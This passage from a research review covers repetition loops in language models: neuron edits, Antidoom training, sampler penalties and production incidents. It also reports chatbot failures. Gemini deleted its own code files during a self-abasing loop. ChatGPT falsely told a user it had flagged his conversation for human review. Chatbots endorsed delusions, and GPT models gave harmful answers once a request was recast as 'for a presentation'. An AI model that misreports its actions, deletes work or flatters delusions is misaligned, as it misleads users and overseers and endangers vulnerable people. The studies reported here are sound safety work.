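The penalty stopped more loops than training did, but training produced more correct answers. The penalty corrected 21 of the untrained model's wrong answers and made 10 of its right answers wrong, while training corrected 26 and made 5 wrong. This fits the two methods' designs, since the penalty also interferes with expressions that a solution has to reuse. Adding the penalty to the trained model reduced loops further but did not reliably change accuracy.

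These figures come from one person's model page, and nobody has reviewed them. The author withdrew an earlier set after finding that 70 of the 100 test problems had also supplied training examples. Two identical training runs differed by 6 points on a 100-problem test, so the gap between 67% and 70% is too small to show a real difference. Training clearly reduced looping, but it fell well short of the near-elimination that Liquid AI reports. With answers of up to 32,000 tokens, the trained model still looped in 34.0% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the untrained one.

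In 18 of the 153 problems in the longer test, the untrained model gave the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the limit. The scoring program counted these as successes, although a user would have waited and paid for thousands of useless tokens.

Some developers already use FTPO as a standard step. According to *Jais 3*, the K2 Horizon models that the Jais team built on went through a short FTPO stage to remove degenerate repetition, but only at the smaller sizes. The Jais 3 models go through this stage at every size, up to 375 billion parameters. The Jais team has published the weights from before and after it, so outsiders could measure its effect on models far larger than those tested so far.

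### Editing weights without training

Lazaridis and colleagues asked whether changing a few components could stop the constellation and episode-list loops in Gemma 4. Their tests showed that a repetition penalty strong enough to suppress those loops can corrupt code, so they looked for a fix that would work without changing the sampler.

The researchers began with a response that had already looped. One layer at a time, they set the output of either the attention mechanism or the *MLP* to zero and measured how much the probability of the loop's next token changed. The MLP is the part of a layer that transforms the vector at each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. These tests pointed to a few candidate layers.

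Within a candidate layer, they scored every neuron $n$ with

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\, \frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

where $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$ and $p(t)$ is the probability of the loop's token. The score estimates how much the log-probability of that token would change if the neuron had no output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at one position, and each extra unit of activation raises the log-probability by 0.3. Its score there is −0.6, so removing it should cut the token's probability to about 55% of its former value. A strongly negative score marks a neuron that supports the loop.

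The 26-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 128 small networks, the experts, and sends every token to only a few of them. The researchers looked for experts that this model used much more often inside a loop than before it. Usage of the three they disabled rose from under 6% of tokens before the loop to over 60% inside it.

The scores only produced a list of candidates, so Lazaridis and colleagues chose among them by editing the weights, generating complete responses to eight list prompts, and counting the loops. They tried switching neurons off, amplifying them, and reversing their sign so that a push towards the loop became a push away from it. They then settled on one edit per model and tested it with new random seeds on six other prompts.

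| Gemma 4 model | Selected edit | Loops while choosing the edit, of 128 | Loops in the held-out test, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons switched off | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts disabled | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

In total, loops in the held-out test fell from 46 to 12 of 384 responses. Scores on general benchmarks did not clearly fall, but the edit to E2B, the smallest model, made its answers less complete. E2B's coverage of the requested lists fell from 79.5% to 69.5%, and it ended fewer responses on its own.

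In E2B, reversing a single neuron removed all 13 loops on the prompts used to find that neuron. The edit worked less well on held-out prompts, where it fixed five of the six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four.

### A weak guide to the right components

The paper's controls limit what we can conclude from the edits about the cause of looping. For every model, the researchers compared the selected edit with five random edits of the same kind and size in the same layers. The selected edit beat all five on E4B with and without reasoning mode, on 31B with reasoning, and on E2B without it. On the 26B model, disabling the selected experts worked no better than disabling random ones. With reasoning on, disabling three random experts cut the loop rate from 10.4% to an average of 5.0%, compared with 4.2% for the selected three.

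The rankings were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on six looping responses from E4B and six from 31B, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had edited. Rankings of the same neurons from different loops on the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.06 on E4B and 0.12 on 31B, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Much of the success must therefore come from testing many edits on complete responses.

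Results from the 31B model suggest why no fixed set of loop neurons emerged. On a prompt about the series *Firefly*, its lists tended to collapse onto the episode "The Message", and on *The Wire* they collapsed onto "The Detail". Switching off only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 responses, while switching off the top neurons from both rankings combined left none. Each wrong answer seems to act as an attractor that depends partly on its own neurons. When the researchers switched off the three strongest loop neurons in E2B, some lists settled on a different constellation.

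It is doubtful that the edits would help with an unfamiliar prompt. Four of the six held-out prompts were rewordings of prompts used to choose the edits, and all the loops occurred on those four. The two new prompts, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, caused no loops even in the original models. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, the overall reduction in loops remained statistically distinguishable from zero, but the reduction in any single model did not.

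In an even smaller test, Fan, Ma and Li (*Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, 2026) deliberately damaged a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by overtraining it on Wikipedia. They then trained it further while building up a fixed adjustment to each token's logit, based on how much the model overused that token. Repeated two-token sequences made up 7.3% of the output after further training alone, and there were none with the strongest adjustment. The test used four prompts and one random seed, and it measured repetition and variety but not whether the text made sense.

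### Antidoom and weight edits on the same prompts

Lazaridis and colleagues also compared their approach with Antidoom on Qwen3.5-4B. They used 400 prompts from the collection Liquid AI released for Antidoom, none of which had been used to choose the edit or train the model. They set the temperature close to zero and capped responses at 4,000 tokens. The edit reversed the sign of 100 neurons.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, by Antidoom's detector | Loops, by Lazaridis and colleagues' detector | GSM8K |
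|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 74 | 88.2% |
| 100-neuron edit | 104 | 42 | 95.2% |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| Antidoom, full pass through the data | 26 | 23 | 15.4% |

Antidoom was clearly better at removing loops. This supports Liquid AI's main claim, since a separate group trained the model and also obtained the result with its own detector. The last row confirms the warning about overtraining, since the model lost much of its ability to do arithmetic along with the loops.

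Antidoom needs enough loops to train on. On Gemma 4 E4B, it collected only 2,080 examples, about a tenth as many as on Qwen. After training on them, the total in the held-out test was still 18 loops out of 96, because four loops were fixed and four new ones appeared. The three-neuron edit had reduced the same 18 loops to 2. A developer may therefore get more from an edit when the model has one narrow, reproducible failure, and more from Antidoom when it loops on many kinds of problem.

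Qwen often failed to finish its answers even when the loops were gone. Antidoom removed the repetition from all 181 responses that had originally looped, but only 68 of them then ended naturally. The other 113 still ran to the 4,000-token limit. Some of these may have been sound reasoning that needed more tokens, and others may have returned to the same ideas without repeating the exact wording. The neuron edit removed the repetition from 111 of the 181, and 57 of those ended naturally.

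### When the loop goes but the problem stays

The difference between stopping a loop and finishing an answer became clearer when Lazaridis and colleagues raised the Gemma models' token limits to 4,000 and 8,000. The two smaller edited models nearly always finished, but the two larger ones often fell into doom loops of self-correction. In one case, the 31B model wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly", but kept revising a single episode title.

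The table covers the three prompts that caused the most trouble, with reasoning on and 48 responses per row.

| Model | Repetition penalty | Ended in a detected loop | Kept correcting itself until the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | None | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, original | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, original | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
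| 31B, edited | None | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, original | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |

Without a repetition penalty, the edits roughly halved the detected loops but increased endless self-correction by even more, so fewer responses finished. A developer who measured only loops would have seen an improvement. A penalty of 1.15 raised the number of finished responses in all four cases, and by more in the edited models than in the originals. The edited models then finished slightly more responses than the originals (32 against 29 on 26B, and 22 against 18 on 31B). The counts are small and the prompts are unusually difficult, so the results show how the failure changes form, not how often it occurs in everyday use.

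One edit also removed useful repetition. Before finishing the list of constellations, the original 31B model worked through the last letters of the alphabet and wrote that no names began with W, X, Y or Z. With a 4,000-token limit and no repetition penalty, it completed the list in 5 of 8 attempts. The edited model usually skipped this check and kept correcting itself, and it completed the list only once.

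Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures reflect missing knowledge. If the model never learned an episode's title, further reasoning won't produce it, and blocking "The Detail" only moves probability to other guesses or to another promise to start again. This would also explain why removing loops raised scores in mathematics, where the model could often work out the answer once it stopped repeating itself.

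In such cases a model needs either the missing fact, for example from a search tool, or the ability to say that it can't complete the list and then stop. The neuron edits provide neither. Antidoom might teach a model to stop if one of the chosen tokens began an admission of ignorance, but the procedure doesn't favour such tokens. Suppressing self-correction is also risky. When the researchers disabled experts that were active during these long revisions, the 26B model began to loop on the list of Pokémon, which it had previously handled without trouble.

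The failure may also begin before the first repeated token, which is the one Antidoom targets. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which Liquid AI cites, reports that models get stuck on an idea before they start repeating the same words. If so, changing that token can leave the underlying attractor in place.

Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation, but the experiments on Gemma did not isolate the cause. A direct test would be to put the correct episode titles in the prompt and run the edited models again. If the doom loops disappeared, missing knowledge would be the cause. If the models kept questioning titles given in the prompt, their tendency to self-correct would need a separate fix.

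## What providers ship and what happens in production

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can set any penalty or retrain the model. Customers of a commercial service can use only the settings the provider accepts, and OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept penalties.

### Penalties in commercial interfaces

OpenAI offers the presence and frequency penalties in two developer interfaces, Chat Completions and the older Completions. Both penalties range from −2 to 2 and are off by default, according to *openai chat completions*, a set of third-party notes last checked against OpenAI's documentation on 23 March 2026. Mistral AI's *Chat Endpoints* also lists a frequency penalty.

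The third-party notes list the frequency penalty, temperature and top-p as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI's own *Create chat completion* is vaguer. It says that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, and refers developers to a separate guide for details.

Some developers learned of the restriction when their software broke. After a user, siva01, reported a fault in the OpenAI module for the website-building system Drupal, another contributor found that requests to the 5.x models failed if they set temperature or top-p. The models didn't allow either penalty, so the contributor removed all four settings. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, one user quoted an error message showing that temperature could only be 1, and another complained that the presence penalty was missing.

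The restriction does not cover every GPT-5 model. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried the settings one by one on gpt-5-chat-latest and found that it accepted both penalties but had no setting for reasoning effort. The restriction therefore seems to depend on whether the model reasons at length before answering.

OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects. In *Missing presence and frequency penalty parameters in the playground*, forum users reported that Responses also lacked the two penalties, although Chat Completions still had them. If that is still true, a developer who follows OpenAI's recommendation can't set either penalty on any model.

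A likely reason for excluding reasoning models is that long reasoning reuses the same names and expressions, which a penalty would suppress. But open reasoning models are especially prone to loops. If OpenAI's are too, its customers can't use a penalty to counter the loops and must rely on OpenAI's training and any controls it runs.

### Defaults in open software

Operators of open models have more choice, but the defaults vary. The table also includes settings covered in earlier sections.

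| Service, software or model | Repetition control | Setting | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions, models without long reasoning | Presence and frequency penalties | 0 by default, −2 to 2 allowed | March 2026, third-party notes |
| OpenAI reasoning models | Presence and frequency penalties | Not accepted | March 2026 notes and undated developer reports |
| Mistral AI chat interface | Frequency penalty | Available | Undated, Mistral AI |
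| llama.cpp server | All three token penalties and DRY | Off by default | Undated, Debian's manual page |
| Ollama | Repetition penalty | 1.1 by default | 2026, Hollows |
| Gemma 4 | None in the default settings | Off | 2026, Lazaridis and colleagues |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | Repetition penalty | 1.05 recommended | 2026, Liquid AI |

The same open model can run without a repetition penalty in llama.cpp and with a penalty of 1.1 in Ollama. An operator who moves it from one to the other may see different loop rates, or different errors in structured output, without changing a setting. Liquid AI recommends a small penalty for its own model but has called the repetition penalty a "band-aid" that can degrade performance.

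We can't tell from these settings what happens inside a chat product. OpenAI and Google choose the sampler settings for ChatGPT and the Gemini app, and either could run a penalty or a loop detector on its servers without offering it to developers. An interface that rejects a penalty shows only that customers can't set one. If a chat product rarely loops, an outsider can't tell whether the reason is training or a hidden control.

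### Loops in a banking-software company

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, give an unusually detailed account of loops in a working system. They work for Shenzhen Sunline Tech, where a language model reads the Java code behind banking transactions and documents it. For each piece of code, the model lists the other methods the code calls, writes out its business rules, and turns those rules into a flowchart in PlantUML, a text format for diagrams.

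The system processed transactions in batches of 20. A normal run took 28 minutes, though the paper also gives that figure as the time for a single transaction. In one server configuration, 8 of 10 runs looped and took 100 to 160 minutes. In another, 3 of 4 runs looped and took 40 to 70 minutes.

So many runs failed partly because each run makes many calls to the model. If a transaction uses $k$ methods and method $i$ requires $D_i$ calls to trace what it depends on, the total is

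$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}(D_i + 2)$$

Suppose that each transaction takes 26 calls, including three tracing calls for each of five methods, and that each batch takes 520. If loops occurred independently in only 1 call in 350, about 77% of batches would still contain at least one, close to the rate that Wang and colleagues observed. A loop rate that looks negligible in a test of single answers can therefore disrupt most runs of an automated system.

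Each of the three tasks had its own kind of loop:

- **Business rules.** In the published example, the model kept producing conditions about restricted accounts. Rules 11 to 16 returned as rules 17 to 22 with the same wording but new numbers, and then began again.
- **Method calls.** The model had to list each method once but repeated `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties`. It left the loop twice to add a correct entry, then returned to it for good.
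- **Flowcharts.** The model wrote a plausible diagram and then repeated `endif`, the statement that closes a branch.

The model's business rules seem to have gone wrong before they began to repeat. Rules 7 to 16 apply one template to five kinds of restriction, and none of these ten rules appears in the reference answer. A control that acts at the first exact repeat would have acted ten rules too late.

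### Three remedies and their results

Wang and colleagues started with greedy decoding because they wanted the same input to give the same output. They tried beam search, a presence penalty and preference training.

| Remedy | Test | Loop rate before | Loop rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search with early stopping | 20 batch runs | 77.3% | 0% |
| Beam search without early stopping | 10 batch runs | 77.3% | 60% |
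| Presence penalty of 1.2 | 30 business-rule cases | 13–30% | 0% |
| Preference training | 30 business-rule cases | 13–30% | 0% |
| Preference training | 25 method-call cases | 60% | 2% |
| Preference training | 28 flowchart cases | 45% | 0% |

The beam search here kept five candidates, each complete once it produced the end token. With early stopping, the search ends once it has five complete candidates, so it drops any that are still looping. Without early stopping, the search can continue looking for a higher-scoring candidate, and a loop can still score close to the other candidates because its tokens are so probable. A thousand tokens at 99.9% each lower the total log-probability by only 1.

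Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search still looped often in open-ended text, but business rules and method lists have a natural end, so early stopping probably finds complete candidates more often. The evidence is also limited to 20 runs, and even with no loops in those runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

Five candidates also needed 62.5 GB of working memory instead of 12.5 GB, so the same machine can serve fewer requests at once. The paper gives an average run time of 27.8 minutes in one place and 33.2 minutes in another, so it is unclear how much time beam search adds to a run without loops.

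The paper's theory gives little support for using five candidates. At the observed loop rate, its formula for the smallest safe number gives about 11.5, not the 3.2 it is supposed to give. The experiments are better evidence, since early stopping left loops in 5% of runs with three candidates and in none with five or ten.

The presence penalty worked only on business rules, where loops remained in 8 to 15% of cases at a penalty of 0.5 and in 1 to 3% at a penalty of 1. At 1.2 the loops disappeared and human ratings of the rules rose by 2%, but at 2 the ratings fell by 5%. Wang and colleagues say the penalty failed on the other two tasks but give no loop rates for them. The lock conditions may explain the failure, because the first legitimate `endif` in a flowchart already triggers the full penalty and further repeats don't increase it.

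The researchers did preference training with DPO, using a correct answer as the chosen example. They made the rejected answers by repeating a statement 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Each task took 15 to 18 hours of GPU time. Training on rejected answers with only two repetitions left loops in 5 to 8% of cases, compared with 0 to 2% for eight or more.

Some of these percentages can't be right as stated. For example, the 2% for method calls is impossible with 25 cases, since one looping case would be 4%. The results come from a single company's preprint. They support the remedies for its three tasks but are too imprecise to rank the remedies.

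Wang and colleagues also found that some of their early settings had never reached the model. They sent requests to vLLM through a program called FastChat, which did not pass on the sampling parameters correctly. An operator who sees no effect from a penalty should therefore check the values that the sampler received before concluding that the penalty is too weak.

### Preference training for document scanning

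A second company tested preference training on a larger scale. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) built models that transcribe scanned documents (optical character recognition, or OCR). They fine-tuned five open models on Brazilian Portuguese pages and then applied DPO to each. For the DPO data, they collected five transcriptions of each page, had another language model score them, and used looping outputs as rejected examples wherever possible.

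An output counted as a loop if it reached the token limit and contained repeated sequences. The table shows the share of 496 benchmark pages whose outputs looped.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
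| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

DPO reduced looping in every model, though some counts are tiny. Nanonets had the largest relative reduction, 87.6%, but it only went from eight pages to one. Gemma's drop from 80 pages to 20 is much stronger evidence. For olmOCR, the paper gives 0.40% in one table and 0.60% in another, a difference of one page.

Fine-tuning alone increased looping on Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 3 pages to 16, and DPO brought it back down only to 7. But the original model transcribed poorly, scoring 0.549 out of 1, compared with 0.819 after fine-tuning and 0.793 after DPO. An operator might reasonably accept four more looping pages for that gain in accuracy. On Gemma, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights raised the loop rate to 52%.

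Cardoso and colleagues claim the lowest loop rate of all the systems they evaluated, but they give no loop rates for the commercial ones. A buyer therefore can't tell from their comparison whether Google's or OpenAI's models loop more or less often on these pages.

### Why one loop slows other requests

A server stores intermediate results for every token in a request so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. These results take up scarce GPU memory, which the server frees only when the request ends. A looping request never produces the end token, so it uses more and more memory until it reaches the token limit, and the server can run fewer other requests in the meantime.

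If a request generates $n$ tokens at a steady speed, the memory it occupies, added up over all its steps, is roughly

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

If a normal answer has 800 tokens and a loop runs to 8,192, the loop takes about 10 times as many steps and, ignoring the prompt, uses about 105 times as much memory summed over those steps. If 1 request in 100 looped, the loops would produce 9% of the tokens and account for about half of this memory use. Their real share of memory use would be smaller because prompts, especially scanned pages, also occupy memory.

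Cardoso and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with up to 30 requests running at once and a limit of 8,192 tokens. They then estimated how long each batch would have taken if looping requests had lasted only as long as the average normal request.

| Batch | Actual time | Estimated time without loops | Average normal request, no loop running | Average normal request, loop running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
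| 1 | 21.7 min | 19.5 min | 54.6 s | 73.2 s |
| 2 | 11.2 min | 10.8 min | 30.8 s | 52.8 s |
| 3 | 7.3 min | 4.2 min | 9.9 s | 11.4 s |

Removing the loops would have shortened the third batch by 42%, which means that they had lengthened it by 74%. The 42% figure is widely repeated, but a summary on daily.dev instead says that fewer than 3% of requests lengthened a batch by over 42%. The "fewer than 3%" may come from the main benchmark, where the same model looped on 2.42% of pages. Cardoso and colleagues' cost analysis does not link that share to the third batch.

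The 74% is also close to a worst case. All the normal requests in that batch had finished nearly three minutes before the end, and after that the machine ran only loops. A busy service would have filled the spare capacity with new requests. In the other two batches, loops added 11% and 4% by the same estimate.

The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out any slowdown of normal requests. Normal requests took 15% to 71% longer on average while a loop was running, but this comparison was not controlled, and the pages processed during loops may have been harder or longer. A cleaner test would run the same pages twice and cut the looping requests short in one run.

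Long outputs can cause the same problems even without repetition. *BenchOverflow* tests ordinary prompts that lead models to write far too much, and lists higher bills and slower service for other users among the risks. An operator who watches only for repeated text would miss these outputs.

### Limits, detectors and retries

The simplest backstop is a limit on the number of new tokens, which bounds how long any kind of loop can run. A low limit also cuts off legitimate long answers, so it suits tasks with a predictable length, such as transcribing a page, which rarely takes 60,000 tokens. A hard mathematics problem may take tens of thousands.

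Changing the prompt or the stopping rule can also reduce looping. Sebastian Raschka suggests asking for a fixed number of items or giving an explicit ending condition. He also warns that a stop phrase can span several tokens, so software that checks only the latest token can miss it. If loops keep recurring in production, he thinks better fine-tuning examples and preference data may be more reliable than an aggressive penalty.

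A loop detector can end a request before it reaches the token limit. Suppose a loop starts at token 800, the detector detects it by token 1,000, and a second attempt takes 800 tokens. The total is 1,800 tokens, compared with 8,192 for a loop that runs to the limit and produces no usable answer. The detector has to check the text as it arrives, because a check at the end can trigger a retry but can't recover the wasted time.

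A retry also needs a different temperature, prompt or model, because under greedy decoding the same model given the same input should produce the same loop again. Cardoso and colleagues point out that detection and repeated runs use additional compute.

Tensorlake's *Stopping Runaway Generation* describes a detector and retry system for extracting tables from documents. When the model starts repeating blank rows, the software stops it, covers the tables already extracted, and sends the altered page back to the model. About 90% of pages need no intervention, and the rest usually need two or three retries. On one page with five tables, the model extracted one table in over 60 seconds without the system and all five in about 20 seconds with it. These are the company's own figures, and the example may be a favourable one.

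Covering up the finished tables changes the input that led to the loop, while a simple retry reuses the same input. This works because a table has a known position on the page, so it can't be used for loops in an essay or a chain of reasoning, where there is no such region to cover.

Loops can cause outages in services that lack adequate safeguards. LlamaIndex's *Engineering Insights* describes several disruptions of LlamaParse, its document-reading service. The post, by George He, names repetition loops as one of the two main causes and says that unusual document formatting made them worse. LlamaIndex also acknowledges that its own engineering was partly responsible for some of the outages.

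### Loops in Gemini

The best-known loop in a commercial product appeared in Google's Gemini in 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records reports from June to early August in which Gemini produced statements such as "I am a failure" while working on a task. In the most widely shared case, while Gemini was trying to fix a coding bug, the output called it a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible universes. According to PC Gamer, it then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

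The output escalated before it became a verbatim loop. The early sentences shared a theme and a template, but each ended differently, so a detector for exact repeats would have reacted late, as it would have with the banking rules. Some cases also had practical consequences. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* describes one from June in which Gemini produced similar statements and then deleted the code files it had created.

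On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said that the company was working on a fix. In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted by Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had already shipped updates to address it. Outsiders can't check the 1% figure. The spokesperson did not say whether the updates changed the model's weights, the sampler or the surrounding software, so the statement is not evidence for either penalties or further training.

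In *Gemini 2.5 Pro enters infinite "\b" repetition loop (65k+ tokens billed)* (2026), a developer reported on 14 January that Gemini 2.5 Pro had begun to output backspace characters in a loop. A failed request ran to the limit of about 65,000 tokens, and Google billed the developer for all of them. The developer had seen the same fault in the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash for months.

The rate of looping may differ between languages. A reply to *Entropy Collapse, Infinite Loops & Counting Failures in Long-Context Generation*, a post on Google's developer forum, described just under 50 further tests of Gemini. The Chinese tests quickly produced two endless loops. The Japanese tests produced none, but the output kept listing items of the same type. English was mostly stable, though about 15% of the tests gave very long or meaningless text. The tests were informal and too few to establish a rate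 for any language.

If the developer's account of the backspace loop is accurate, Google's hidden settings almost certainly did not include a full-context frequency penalty of 0.1 or more for those requests. After a thousand copies, a penalty of 0.1 would have lowered the backspace token's logit by 100, far more than the largest margin Chen and Wang measured in any loop. Google could still have been applying a penalty with a short window or a fixed maximum, since the loop could have continued despite either.

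## Undesirable drift in conversations with commercial chatbots

A chatbot can keep supporting a false belief for weeks without repeating a sentence word for word. A token penalty does little in such a conversation, so developers rely mainly on post-training, along with software that detects risky messages. OpenAI has published several measurements of its own changes. Outside researchers have tested its models with their own prompts and with the chat logs of people who came to harm.

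### Harmful answers from GPT-4o

For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT. The Center wrote 60 prompts that a vulnerable teenager might send about self-harm, eating disorders or drug use. Researchers sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's API and labelled the 1,200 responses by hand. They judged 638 (53%) harmful, meaning that the answer could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Johnson and Huo report rates of 44% for self-harm, 66% for eating disorders and 50% for drug use.

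The prompts were risky by design, so 53% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users get harmful answers. The figure is also less precise than one from 1,200 independent responses, because repeats of the same prompt tend to get similar answers. If every repeat of a prompt got the same verdict, the effective sample size would be 60, and the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points instead of 3.

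This part of the test can't show a shift from good to bad, because each response answered a single prompt with no conversation before it. Under Johnson and Huo's $n^*$ formula, a harmful answer here is an immediate tip.

The researchers also held three conversations of up to two hours each, posing as 13-year-olds. In the one about self-harm, the chatbot first gave harmful advice within 2 minutes of the account being registered, and it gave a suicide plan after 65 minutes. Johnson and Huo consider the rising severity consistent with their theory, in which each piece of bad content makes more bad content likely. But the researchers were working through 20 prepared prompts, so the plan may have come late only because they asked for it late. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to make the same request at the start of a new conversation and again after an hour of talk.

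Two observations more closely resemble tipping. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could get a harmful answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation. The Associated Press also reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. Its report on PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, describes ChatGPT typically warning against a risky activity and then providing a detailed plan for it. The output changed from acceptable to undesirable, but nobody measured where in the text this happened or what triggered it.

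### The same kind of test on later models

In October 2025 the Center published a second test, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, with 120 prompts for each model. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them, more than GPT-4o did, according to Futurism. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 was also more likely to continue a risky conversation.

In the first test, GPT-4o wrote fictional suicide notes after 72 minutes of conversation, but in the second it refused to write one. The long conversation may have made the model less likely to refuse, but the wording of the requests may also have differed, and OpenAI could have updated the model between the tests.

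In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sent 30 of the Center's prompts 100 times each to three versions of GPT-5. They replied to every answer with "This is for a presentation" and used GPT-4o to score both the first and second answers.

| Model | Harmful answers to the original prompt | Harmful answers after "This is for a presentation" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 30.7% |
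| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% | 39.3% |

On these figures, GPT-5.1 did much worse than the model it replaced. Adding one sentence also raised the share of harmful answers from both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which shows that a small change in context can turn a safe answer into a harmful one.

The GPT-5.2 row is doubtful because the paper's statistical tests for that model don't match the percentages it reports. The tests would instead fit rates of harmful answers of about 61% and 74%. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental-health chatbot that did better than GPT-5 in the same comparison. The gap between 20.3% in this paper and 53% in the Center's test of GPT-5 shows how much the result depends on the prompts and on who judges the answers.

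All three GPT-5 models gave safe answers to every request in a set of plainly unsafe ones. Stamatis and colleagues also ran scripted conversations of 9 and 11 turns, in which the user gradually recast a request about self-harm or suicide as hypothetical or academic. At least 98.9% of each model's responses were safe. The models therefore rarely gave unsafe answers under this known form of gradual pressure, but they still gave harmful answers to many less obvious questions.

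### A conversation of a million words

Test conversations are short compared with the ones that led to public concern. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed one of these with the user's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The user, Allan Brooks, and ChatGPT exchanged over a million words, mostly in May 2025. For nearly a month, ChatGPT supported Brooks's beliefs that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him.

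The conversation ended with a smaller drift that is easier to follow. Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he questioned this, it replied that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added a manual one. A few hours later, it described several critical flags and a "high-severity incident" awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review nor see whether an automatic system had flagged anything.

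ChatGPT kept making the same false claim in different words and with more detail, so neither a loop detector nor a repetition penalty would have stopped it. Software that classifies meaning might have caught it. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages when he applied them to the transcript, which suggests that existing methods could detect them.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the second gave general advice about false answers. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. His analysis covers one person and one period, so it can't show how common such conversations are or whether a later model would have behaved differently.

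### Chat logs from nineteen people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 19 logs from people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of them came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and some had already appeared in news reports. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but a few very long ones raised the average to 82. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

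The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages and implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

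Moore and colleagues found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. They present this link as a correlation. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot probably both write more and write more romantically.

The chatbot's safety responses were unreliable. After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%, but the second is probably an error because it matches the rate for discouragement.

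All the participants had come to harm, and the study had no comparison group. The percentages therefore describe conversations that went wrong, and we can't use them to estimate how often conversations go wrong. We also can't conclude from them that a chatbot's message made a user's delusion worse, since the user might have developed it anyway.

### How a delusion keeps going

The same group looked at the order of the messages for signs of influence. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, modelled the probability $p$ that the next message would endorse a delusion. For a chatbot message, their model has the form

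$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{user}}\, z_{\text{user}} + \beta_{\text{bot}}\, z_{\text{bot}}$$

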